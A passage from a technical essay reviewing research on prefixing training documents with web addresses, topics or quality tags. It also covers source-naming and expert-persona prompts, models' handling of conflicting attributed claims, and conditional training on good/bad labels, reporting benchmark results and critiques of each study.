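The drop to 50.3 without a cooldown comes mostly from two benchmarks. CommonsenseQA falls from the standard model's 64.8 to 37.2, and the harder of two school science tests falls from 42.7 to 28.8, while no other score drops by more than about 5 points. With the cooldown, both scores nearly match or exceed the standard model's. The cooldown is only a tenth of the training data and could hardly have taught all of that knowledge from scratch, so the model probably had it already but failed to use it in text without an address. Spreading the untagged text throughout training also works, with an average of 56.4. A 20 percent cooldown gives 56.8, and a 30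 percent cooldown gives 56.2.

The benchmark gain does not appear in the loss on untagged text. Measured as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (lower is better), MeCo scored 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. StepFun says it tagged the training data of *Step 3.5 Flash* because metadata reduces uncertainty about the text that follows. That is true while the tag is present, but it doesn't explain why a model should do better on benchmarks once the tag is removed.

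### The rise on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the benchmark that comes closest to measuring reliability. MeCo's score on it rose from 35.2 to 38.5 in the main experiment. This gain calls for caution because it was not consistent across model sizes. In the table above, the score rose in all three comparisons at 1.6 billion parameters, by as much as 7.5 points on C4, but fell at 600 million and 3 billion and barely changed at 8 billion. If addresses taught models to prefer accurate sources, the larger models should benefit too, because they have learned more facts that could help distinguish accurate sources.

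A model can also score higher on this benchmark without knowing more. The standard model's score fell from 39.1 after its first 16 billion tokens to 35.2 at the end of training, perhaps because it was learning popular misconceptions. Among the fully trained models with 1.6 billion parameters, the one without a cooldown scored highest when tested with no address, at 41.0, but had the lowest overall average.

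The scores with other tags don't fit the reliability explanation either. Models scored 37.9 when trained with random strings, 38.1 with bare suffixes such as "org" and 38.6 with generated topics. The model trained with full addresses scored 35.6, about the same as the standard model. Full addresses contain the domain, so a model that learned reliability from domains should have been able to learn it from full addresses too.

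### Random strings in place of addresses

To find out why addresses help, Gao and colleagues trained more models with 1.6 billion parameters, replacing the address before each document with something else. All of these training runs included a cooldown.

| What stands before the document | Ten-task average |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 55.7 |
| Domain, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
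| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| A random string for each address, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model, such as "Technology leader biography" | 56.6 |
| Domain if among the most common 0.2 percent, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain if among the most common 2 percent, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Suffix only, such as "org" | 56.2 |

When a random string such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0 replaces Wikipedia's address, the model can't connect it with what newspapers have written about Wikipedia. It also can't use an ending such as "edu" to guess that a university runs a site. Random strings still produced the full gain, so the gain appears to come from grouping documents by site rather than from a site's reputation.

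But a model would also need this grouping to learn how reliable each site is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned this kind of reliability for random tags. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the model learned how reliable each site is.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may come to favor useful sources. It would then be adjusting its own mixture of training data, much as developers do by hand when they include more of one kind of text and less of another. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial biographies in which putting a special token in front of the useful documents helped a model memorize them. Their other hypothesis is that the tags only help the model organize the corpus.

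Favoring useful sources involves something like a judgment of quality, whereas a model that only organized the corpus could separate recipes from court rulings without ranking them. However, "useful" is broader than "true". For example, a site of worked exercises might be useful for benchmarks because of its format.

Several of the ablations fit the idea of mere organization at least as well. Topics did almost as well as domains, even though a careful biography and a careless one can share a topic. If the gain depended on separating accurate sites from inaccurate ones, topics should have done clearly worse. The test isn't clean, because the instructions for writing topics also asked for the document's genre or source, and one of the suggested labels, "gaming forum", carries some information about reliability.

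Rare sites also seem to contribute. The most common 2 percent of domains each have more than about 100 documents and together cover 65 percent of the text. When Gao and colleagues labeled only those domains, the average score was 0.4 points lower than when they labeled all domains. The rarer domains often have far fewer than 100 documents each, which gives the model little evidence of a site's accuracy, although even a handful of pages can share a subject and a layout. The difference in scores is small, though, and each score comes from one run.

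Gao and colleagues infer from another comparison that putting an address in front of each document helps the model cope with unrelated text. Developers pack several documents into each training sequence to use hardware efficiently, and some let the model draw on all the earlier text in the sequence, including unrelated documents. Allowing this lowered the standard model's average from 55.7 to 55.0, but MeCo's only from 56.7 to 56.6. The model doesn't need to know anything about a source's quality to benefit from addresses in this way.

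There is also no single correct way to group a corpus. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) divided 115,839 documents by source category, by similarity of meaning, and by gradient, which is the change that training on a document would make to a model. The three groupings differed substantially, and those by meaning and by gradient matched each other even less than either matched the source categories. The sources were seven broad categories rather than individual sites, but the result makes it less surprising that addresses and topics can both help. A model may benefit from many different groupings, few of which would have to separate accurate from inaccurate text.

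### Which labels help, and where they stand

Later work reproduced a benefit from addresses, but not from MeCo itself. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier selected for educational value. They placed each page's full address between two special symbols. Instead of a cooldown, they left the space between the symbols empty for a random 10 percent of the data throughout training. At test time, they gave the models the empty pair to mark the source as unknown.

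Training with web addresses raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.8 when the model was given five worked examples. The model trained with addresses matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Adding only empty symbols gave 46.7, so the symbols did not cause the gain. Quality scores (46.6) and labels for topic and format (46.7) did not raise the average either. Adding them to the address removed the benefit, with an average of 46.1 for the address and quality score and 46.0 for all three labels together.

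Fan and colleagues' copy of MeCo scored 46.7, no better than standard training. They suggest that the different data, models and benchmark software may be responsible. The corpus is a plausible cause, because FineWeb-Edu has already lost most of its poor pages, so a model has less to gain from telling the remaining sites apart. But that can't be the whole explanation, because addresses did help on FineWeb-Edu when untagged text was mixed in throughout training. Gao and colleagues found instead that saving the untagged text for a final cooldown worked slightly better than mixing it in throughout. Two separate projects have therefore found that addresses help, but only one has found that a cooldown works better than a mixture.

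*Beyond URLs* used the same setup to test finer labels and labels placed after the document. The figures below are again averages over nine benchmarks with five worked examples. Standard training scores 46.7.

| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, about 30 levels | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
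| Topic and format, unlimited categories | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five fixed symbols, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

This table explains most of the apparent conflict over quality scores. The scorer rates educational value from 0 to 5, but FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that round to 3 or higher, which leaves three possible rounded scores. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* used these rounded scores, so it tested whether labels that separate good pages from very good ones help. *Beyond URLs* kept the first decimal of the score and found that quality labels helped about half as much as addresses.

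*Beyond URLs* attributes the improvement to finer labels, but the number of categories can't be the only factor. The coarse labels for topic and format distinguish 576 kinds of document and didn't improve the score, while labels with about 30 levels of quality raised it by 0.6 points. Topic and format labels may add little because a page's opening lines usually reveal both. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because the researchers averaged three runs for every label that beat standard training, but not for the standard model or the labels that failed to beat it.

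The effect of a label also depends on its position. A coarse quality score, with three levels, helps when it comes after the document, where the model has to predict it from the text, but not when it comes before. A fine score, with about 30 levels, helps only when it comes before. Probes showed that the model trained to predict the fine score represented quality slightly better than the one trained to predict the coarse score, but represented topic worse. The researchers attribute this to the model specializing too much in grading. Placing the address before the document and a coarse quality score after it worked no better than using the address alone.

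The last row suggests that grouping doesn't explain everything. Adding the same five symbols to every document gives the model no information about any particular one, yet it produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for addresses. *Beyond URLs* found that the model used the symbols differently depending on the text, paying less attention to the fourth symbol in high-quality documents than in poorer ones. The model seems to have used the extra positions to store information it had inferred about the text's quality. Part of the benefit of an address might likewise come from the extra positions it occupies.

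Unlike a domain, a full address often ends with the page's title, so it also reveals some of the words to come. When *Beyond URLs* trained a model with only this last part, the training loss fell almost as fast as with the whole address, but the benchmark scores were lower. Much of the drop in loss seems to come from copying words out of the address, while the domain seems to improve benchmark scores in some other way.

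### What the model learns about each source

*Beyond URLs* also provides some direct evidence of what changes inside the model. The researchers gave the trained models untagged documents and used probes to predict which of 13 journalists wrote a *Guardian* article, what a page is about, and which of three quality levels it has. The standard model did worst on all three tasks. Training with addresses was among the best methods for identifying the quality level and the journalist, the latter being a test of writing style.

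A model trained with addresses therefore represents more than style. But "quality" here means the educational value a classifier assigned, and a clear, well-organized lesson can score highly even if it contains a wrong date. None of the probes tested whether the model could tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones.

The text that these models write suggests that subject and tone dominate. Fan and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without a tag and then exaggerated the difference:

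score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

Setting γ to 1 is the same as supplying the tag, and a higher γ strengthens the tag's influence. Given the address of a medical news site and the words "Paris is known for", a model wrote that the city was the home of several great discoveries, including insulin and the X-ray, though insulin was discovered in Canada and X-rays in Germany. Given the address of the *New York Times*, the same model produced a neat numbered list that called Paris the largest city in Europe. With a tag for fashion blogs and a γ of 2, another model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him "because of his taste in makeup".

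These few samples come from small models with the tag's influence deliberately increased, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But they show that a tag can change an answer's subject and form while the answer stays false. The topic and format tags steered answers effectively even though they had brought no gain in training, so a model can learn to use a tag well without getting better at untagged questions.

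A study of news articles gives better evidence that models learn what different sources assert. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English news, with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", once with one country's tag and once with another's. A model passed if it preferred the right answer under both tags.

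Every model in the main comparison received the tags at test time, so the models differed only in whether they had also trained with tags. Training with tags raised the pass rate from 6.04 to 7.78 percent in 1-billion-parameter models and from 21.36 to 24.13 percent in 3-billion-parameter models. When Mukherjee and colleagues scored the answers for one country at a time, accuracy rose by 6.7 points in the smaller models and 9.2 in the larger.

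The questions and possible answers stayed the same, so a shift in tone or format can't explain the change. The models had learned to connect facts with the places where they apply. This is close to what output transfer requires, because the tag selects among answers the model already has. But it doesn't show that the models learned which sources are reliable, since an Indian newspaper and an American one can both be right about their own country's census. Even models that had never trained with the tags sometimes switched correctly, because the tags named the country in plain words. A web domain doesn't state a site's accuracy that plainly.

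### Why short prompts are a problem

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the model was given five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it was given none. This may be because a model that is often told the source gets less practice at working it out, as experiments on artificial languages suggest in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025).

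The training data are strings of symbols, each built from a single starting symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Each string comes from one of these grammars, which represents the hidden source.

A tag states which set of rules applied in the first round, the first three rounds or all five. During training, half the strings carried this tag and the other half carried blank symbols. In the main tests, all strings had blanks. The model received the beginning of a string and completed it, and Higuchi and colleagues counted how often the completed string obeyed the rules.

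| Rounds described by the tag in training | 5 symbols given | 10 given | 25 given | 50 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First round | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

After only five symbols, models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. After 25 or 50, they did about as well as the untagged model or a few points better. Probes showed that, after five symbols, the activations of the models with detailed tags contained almost no information about which grammar was in use, while the untagged model's contained some. By 50 or 100 symbols, this difference had largely disappeared.

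The explanation follows from how a model predicts text when it doesn't know the source. Let x be the prompt, y the continuation, and j the hidden source. Then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

To continue a prompt, the model has to estimate how likely the prompt is to have come from each source and how each source would continue it. When a tag gives the source, the model only gets better at continuing text from a known source. It can learn to recognize the source only from the untagged half of the data.

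Identifying the source could make a model more accurate. In the two classes of source from the previous section, claims are true 95 and 60 percent of the time. Suppose a prompt comes from the more careful class and the model knows which version of the claim is true. If it is 90 percent sure of the class, it gives the true version a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.915. If it can't tell the classes apart, the probability is 0.775. The model knows just as much about both classes in either case, but it makes less use of that knowledge when it can't identify the source.

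This account fits less well with the finding that all the models had practically the same loss on untagged strings. At each of the five positions that Higuchi and colleagues checked, the losses differed by no more than 0.0005 nats. They argue that weaker recognition of the source and better prediction for a known source roughly cancel out. For that to hold after five symbols, however, the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly, even though one model's completions obeyed the rules 81 percent of the time and another's never did. The test may instead magnify small errors. A single wrong symbol makes a whole string count as a failure, so mistakes too rare to affect the average loss could still ruin most completions. The experiment shows that tags can weaken a model's recognition of a text's source, but the size of the effect in the table may not carry over to ordinary text.

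The lengths don't carry over directly either, because five symbols of an artificial grammar aren't comparable to five words of English. Still, the pattern agrees with the probe results in *Beyond URLs*, where training with addresses improved the model's representation of style and quality. Those probes used the model's activations up to 100 tokens into a document, when it has seen plenty of text to recognize the source from. The tests of MeCo's benchmark gains also used five worked examples, so they don't show whether its cooldown prevents the problem on short prompts.

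Short prompts are an important case for reliability because they contain almost no sign of what kind of document they belong to. Given only "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might blend answers from accurate and inaccurate sites, even if it has learned exactly how accurate thousands of sites are. Worked examples supply some of the missing context, and a user can supply the rest by putting a reliable site's address before the question.

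## Does naming a trusted source make a model's answers more accurate?

Putting a well-chosen web address before a question can raise a model's score by several points. An address carries information about a site's subject and format as well as its accuracy, and experiments so far provide little evidence that the information about accuracy causes the improvement.

Gao and colleagues compared the domains of a trivia site and an anonymous image board on three benchmarks besides CommonsenseQA, all without worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions the MeCo model answered correctly.

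| Domain before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 69.6 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 66.7 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 70.7 |

CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and the other three tests cover school science. The model scored highest on all four with the trivia site, factmonster.com. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, most of the difference between the trivia site and the image board comes from the trivia site raising the score. The image board lowered it by about a point or less, which could be chance, since each test had at most 1,000 questions.

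Gao and colleagues also made up nine addresses to suit their ten benchmarks, without trying alternatives, and tested them with five worked examples before each question. With the addresses, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while that of a standard model trained without addresses rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

With worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model gained only 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA from the invented quizsmart.com, compared with 6.2 from the trivia site without them. Worked examples already show the model that a short answer follows each question, so an address that suggests a quiz adds less information. This fits the idea that much of the larger gain came from format. It isn't conclusive, because the worked examples also have correct answers and so may suggest an accurate source.

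A made-up site has no record of accuracy for a model to learn, so its effect must come from the words in its name. Eight of the nine names refer to a quiz, a test or an assessment. Gao and colleagues used the ninth, factcheckfun.com, for TruthfulQA. It raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1, but the standard model gained slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1. So a model didn't need to train with addresses to benefit from one on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that comes closest to measuring reliability. The two models also gained about equally on CommonsenseQA. The averages imply that most of the MeCo model's extra gain came from three benchmarks about everyday physics, social situations and the meaning of pronouns.

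An address has a clearer effect on tone. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short passages with en.wikipedia.org in front and another 4,096 without it, then scored them with a program that detects toxic comments. The address made both models' text less toxic, and the MeCo model's text improved more. With the address, its text was several times less toxic than the standard model's text without one. These results show that the models had learned Wikipedia's tone, but they don't measure accuracy, because a factual error such as a wrong date doesn't make a passage more toxic.

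### The missing control

To separate accuracy from genre, researchers would need to compare the trivia site factmonster.com with an unreliable site in the same format, such as a quiz site whose answer keys are full of mistakes. If the model did worse with the unreliable site's address, the quiz format couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could also train a model on two artificial quiz sites with random names and the same kinds of questions, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and then ask it about subjects that neither site had covered.

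An ordinary multiple-choice score might miss the effect even then. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the model believes with probability q that the first is true, and that a source is right with probability r. The probability that the source gives the first answer is

p = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

which rearranges to

p − ½ = 2(q − ½)(r − ½)

If the source is right more than half the time, p is above ½ whenever q is. For q = 0.9, p is 0.86 for the site that is right 95 percent of the time and 0.58 for the site that is right 60 percent of the time. The first answer is more probable in both cases. A benchmark that counts only the most probable answer would give the same score for both sites, even if the model had learned their accuracy perfectly. The same holds with more than two options, as long as the source makes each mistake equally often.

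In this simple model, the score can change only on questions that a source gets wrong more often than right, such as questions about popular misconceptions. CommonsenseQA asks about everyday matters and probably contains few of these, so reliability probably doesn't explain most of the 7.3-point difference between the trivia site and the image board. A better test would measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or have it write many answers and count how often they are right.

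Fan and colleagues come closest to controlling for genre. They trained separate models with different kinds of label. At test time, they gave the models five worked examples and chose labels by hand to match each benchmark. Web addresses raised the average score from 47.8 to 48.3. Labels that gave only a topic and a format, and no source, raised it from 46.7 to 47.5.

On CommonsenseQA, the topic and format label raised the score by 3.4 points, and the address raised it by 0.9. Part of the larger gain made up for a loss, since the model trained with topic and format labels scored 2.5 points below a standard model without a label and 0.9 points above it with one. Some formats are more accurate than others, so even these labels may carry a little information about reliability. But the result shows that a label can produce gains of this size without identifying a reliable source.

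### Asking for Wikipedia in words

A user can also name a source in an ordinary sentence, even if the model was trained without tags. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions for ChatGPT and other models of the time. They wanted the models to quote more text memorized from Wikipedia, reasoning that quoted text is less likely to be invented.

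The quoting score is the percentage of 25-character sequences (about five words each) in a model's explanation that appear exactly in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own pages score 99.9 percent, and random documents from a large mixed collection score about 17 percent. The table shows some of the results for ChatGPT on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Instruction after the question | Quoting from Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | Correct answers (Natural Questions) | Correct answers (TriviaQA) |
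|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Use information from Wikipedia | 35.3 | 32.9 | 76.3 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 32.4 | 74.3 |
| A statement by an "expert editor for Wikipedia" | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the instructions to use Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, which differ only in the site's name. Replacing Wikipedia with Reddit lowered quoting by 8.8 points, but accuracy by only 1.3 points on one set of questions and 0.5 on the other. Naming GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, worked about as well as naming Reddit. The expert editor's statement named Wikipedia and expressed confidence in the answer, yet it led to fewer correct answers than the instruction to use Reddit. A request's wording seems to affect accuracy at least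 as much as the source it names.

Some other models gained more. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, got about a fifth more of the Natural Questions right when told to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. But Weller and colleagues compared this instruction only with no instruction, so the gain may not come from Wikipedia's name.

In a manual check of 200 answers, 20 percent of those that quoted Wikipedia least contained invented information, compared with 6 percent of those that quoted it most. Quoting may not explain the difference, because models also quoted more when a question was about something that often appears in training data, and they tend to answer such questions better anyway. Answers that quote more can also be wrong. When asked to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, one model answered "Only you can remember", with an explanation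 that shared more wording with Wikipedia than its answer without the instruction did.

The instruction had almost no effect on quoting in a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, but a closely related model with that training quoted about twice as much. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on post-training, whereas the MeCo model learned to use addresses during pretraining.

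### Expert roles

Another common technique is to tell the model that it is an expert. If models group truthful writers into personas, as Joshi and colleagues propose, an expert role might select a more accurate persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on nine models and 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Most roles were a single line, such as "You are an expert in biology."

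An expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most, improving on 37 percent of tasks when the role matched the field of each question. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks when given very narrow expert roles, and better on half as many.

The experiment also included experts in the wrong field, a control that the web-address tests lack. For example, a model might answer questions about popular misconceptions as an expert in fact-checking or as an expert in chess, so that only the relevance of the expertise changes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared experts in an unrelated field, a related field and the right field, and found that each step toward the right field raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

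Each step from a broad field of expertise toward a specific one added 0.8 points. But another model wrote the expert roles after reading the question, so a role such as "expert in Minoan civilization" may also work as a hint.

Irrelevant details sometimes had much larger effects. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Taking the worst of 12 names or six colors exaggerates the problem, since some will do badly by chance. But a separate analysis found such details also lowered accuracy on average.

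The largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse when playing less educated people. This is a form of output transfer, in which the model gives worse answers when it imitates someone who knows less. Improving answers with an expert role is harder because the role can't add knowledge. It can help only if the model's usual answers don't already make full use of what it has learned.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a larger drop in accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with the shortest description of an expert, and 66.3 percent with the longest. In one example, a model without a role correctly answered that the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below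 3, when there is only one.

The same roles often improved the form of an answer. When a model asked to draft an email to a supervisor played a writing expert, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, and its score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. With a "safety monitor" role, a model refused 70.9 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 53.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they didn't test this directly. They also used longer role descriptions than the one-line roles Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, which may be one reason they found more harm.

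Xiao, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and presentation separately in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026). They asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 without telling it which prompt had produced the answer.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
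| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Expert role selected for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 |

Expert roles made the answers seem more knowledgeable and less clear, but no more accurate. The selected roles also made them longer, with more caveats and technical terms. The accuracy ratings came from one model, and nobody checked the answers against known facts. Still, like the exam results, the ratings show no dependable gain in accuracy from expert roles.

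### Conflicting claims from named sources

In all of these experiments, the model answered from memory. Models also read documents from named sources and have to decide which ones to believe. A model could be good at this even if naming a source doesn't improve its answers from memory.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a matching web address. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy. For example, a model might have to answer a question about an agency's budget that only a character in a story had mentioned. The researchers told the models to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to say when they didn't know the answer. Every model, including leading ones from early 2025, failed more than 35 percent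 of the time, and most repeated the unreliable claim nearly every time.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reason step by step before answering did best. All of them could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, but they didn't consistently use that distinction in their answers.

Style may have helped the models, because text with an encyclopedia's address was always written like an encyclopedia. The models made more mistakes on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and the other from a site known to be unreliable. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the two articles in each pair were harder to tell apart because their styles were similar.

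*Whose Facts Win?* removes style from the comparison by putting two conflicting claims about a fictional person, place or product into identically formatted tables. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named individual or social media account (such as @GrantedMortal7505), then measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. If a model gave claim A a probability of 50 percent without sources and 60 percent when A came from an agency and B came from a social media account, its preference for the agency would be 10 points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second table.

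The 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, ranked the sources similarly. Overall, government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both other kinds of source. The models also favored newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Only the attribution changed, so style can't explain these preferences.

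However, repeating a table was enough to reverse the ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference | Source the models favor |
|---|---|---|
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
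| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Unlike a second independent account, a second copy from the same account adds no evidence for a claim. Yet a second copy changed the models' preference by 30 points, while a second account without another copy changed it by only 6. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training combined with an instruction to consider credibility worked better in the one small model tested. It reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent when an agency's claim competed with a repeated claim from no named source.

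This experiment can't show whether trusting an agency over a newspaper makes answers more accurate, because both claims were fictional and equally plausible. The invented sources also had no record of accuracy, so the models could rely only on the reputation of each type of source.

A source's reputation also competes with how well it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four participants disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. One of them, an analyst, presented the same kind of estimate in different ways, and the model then gave its own estimate. To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

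SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other participants who took a side. In one case the others put customer retention at about 82 percent and the analyst put it at 49 percent. If the model estimated 55 percent, the index would be (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. A value of 0 means that the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means that it equals the analyst's estimate.

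When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare claim had little influence. A plausible description of the method moved the models much closer to the analyst's number, and statistics moved them further, even when the statistics were impossible. One version gave a margin of error for 2,400 customers that spanned only 0.06 percentage points, when it should have spanned about 3.5. Across the models and subjects, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. The index was 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones with Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.48 and 0.58 with GPT-5.4.

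Technical language had little more influence on the models than a bare claim when it described a method that was wrong for the task. When Pradhan and Goley gave the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible margin of error at least 95 percent of the time. They rarely caught a more technical error in the marketing example, so in that case they may have lacked the knowledge to detect it. Even when a model questioned a figure in its reasoning, it often relied on the analyst's claim. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" and still planned to estimate between 52 and 55 percent.

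Presentation had its greatest effect when the analyst stood alone, and much less when others agreed. The index alone can't show this, because its scale changes with the number of participants who agree with the analyst. If two of the other three participants had also said 49 percent, c would be 60, and the same estimate of 55 would give an index of 0.45 instead of 0.82. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare indices only between chats with the same level of agreement. Better evidence comes from experiments on the internal activations of Qwen 32B, where the words describing the method had a large effect on the estimate when the analyst was alone and almost none when a majority agreed.

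Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that this produced general skepticism, because every model that became less reliant on impossible statistics also became less reliant on valid ones. That description is too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also became more selective, with drops of 0.39 and 0.18. The checklist made the analyst more influential on Qwen 32B in both cases.

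## What do models learn from text labelled good or bad?

A model given a web address has to infer the quality of a site's text, whereas a good/bad tag labels each piece of text directly. Small models have learned to follow these tags closely. After the "good" tag, they write much less of the kind of text that the scorer rates as bad. But the scorers in these experiments detect insults, personal details, untidy code and dangerous content. They don't check whether a statement is true, so a polite falsehood gets the same tag as a polite truth.

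### Conditional training on three sentences

In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues give a sentence x the "good" symbol if its score R(x) reaches a threshold t, and the "bad" symbol otherwise. The meaning of "good" therefore depends on how the scorer calculates R(x).

For toxicity, R(x) is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, as estimated by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. For personal information, R(x) is minus the number of personal details per character, as counted by Scrubadub, which searches for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and for names of people, places and organizations. A sentence is labelled good for toxicity only if its probability of being toxic is at most 0.00056, and good for personal information only if Scrubadub finds no personal details. The table applies both rules to the same three sentences, with invented probabilities.

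| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Toxicity tag | Personal details found | Personal-information tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | 0.0002 | good | 2 (both place names) | bad |
| Only an idiot would say Melbourne. | 0.97 | bad | 1 (a place name) | bad |
| It has a famous opera house. | 0.0003 | good | 0 | good |

The first sentence is false, because the capital is Canberra. Correcting it would change neither tag.

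When a model writes prose after the "good" symbol, the software stops it from generating either symbol, so it continues as if it were still inside a good sentence. In Python code, the symbols come before every line, so Korbak and colleagues blocked only the "bad" symbol, let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted the symbols afterward.

### How much the tags changed

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, taken either from the Pile, a mixed collection of text, or from Python files. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard training and with four other ways of using the same scores:

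| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others to fill the gap |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each token in a low-scoring sentence |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each sentence's weight in training by exp(R(x)/β), so that low-scoring sentences count for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights text in a similar way, but by how far its score exceeds the score the model predicted |

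Each model generated 4,096 samples, which were scored. Conditional training cut the average probability of toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and also gave the lowest scores for personal information. Filtering did slightly better than conditional training on Python formatting. Unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity, and the two weighting methods had little effect.

Conditional training did little harm to general ability. Korbak and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, and conditional training gave the best balance between this divergence and the reduction in unwanted text. Filtering produced the largest divergence for two of the three properties. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, conditional training did slightly better than standard training. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks,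 the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the standard model.

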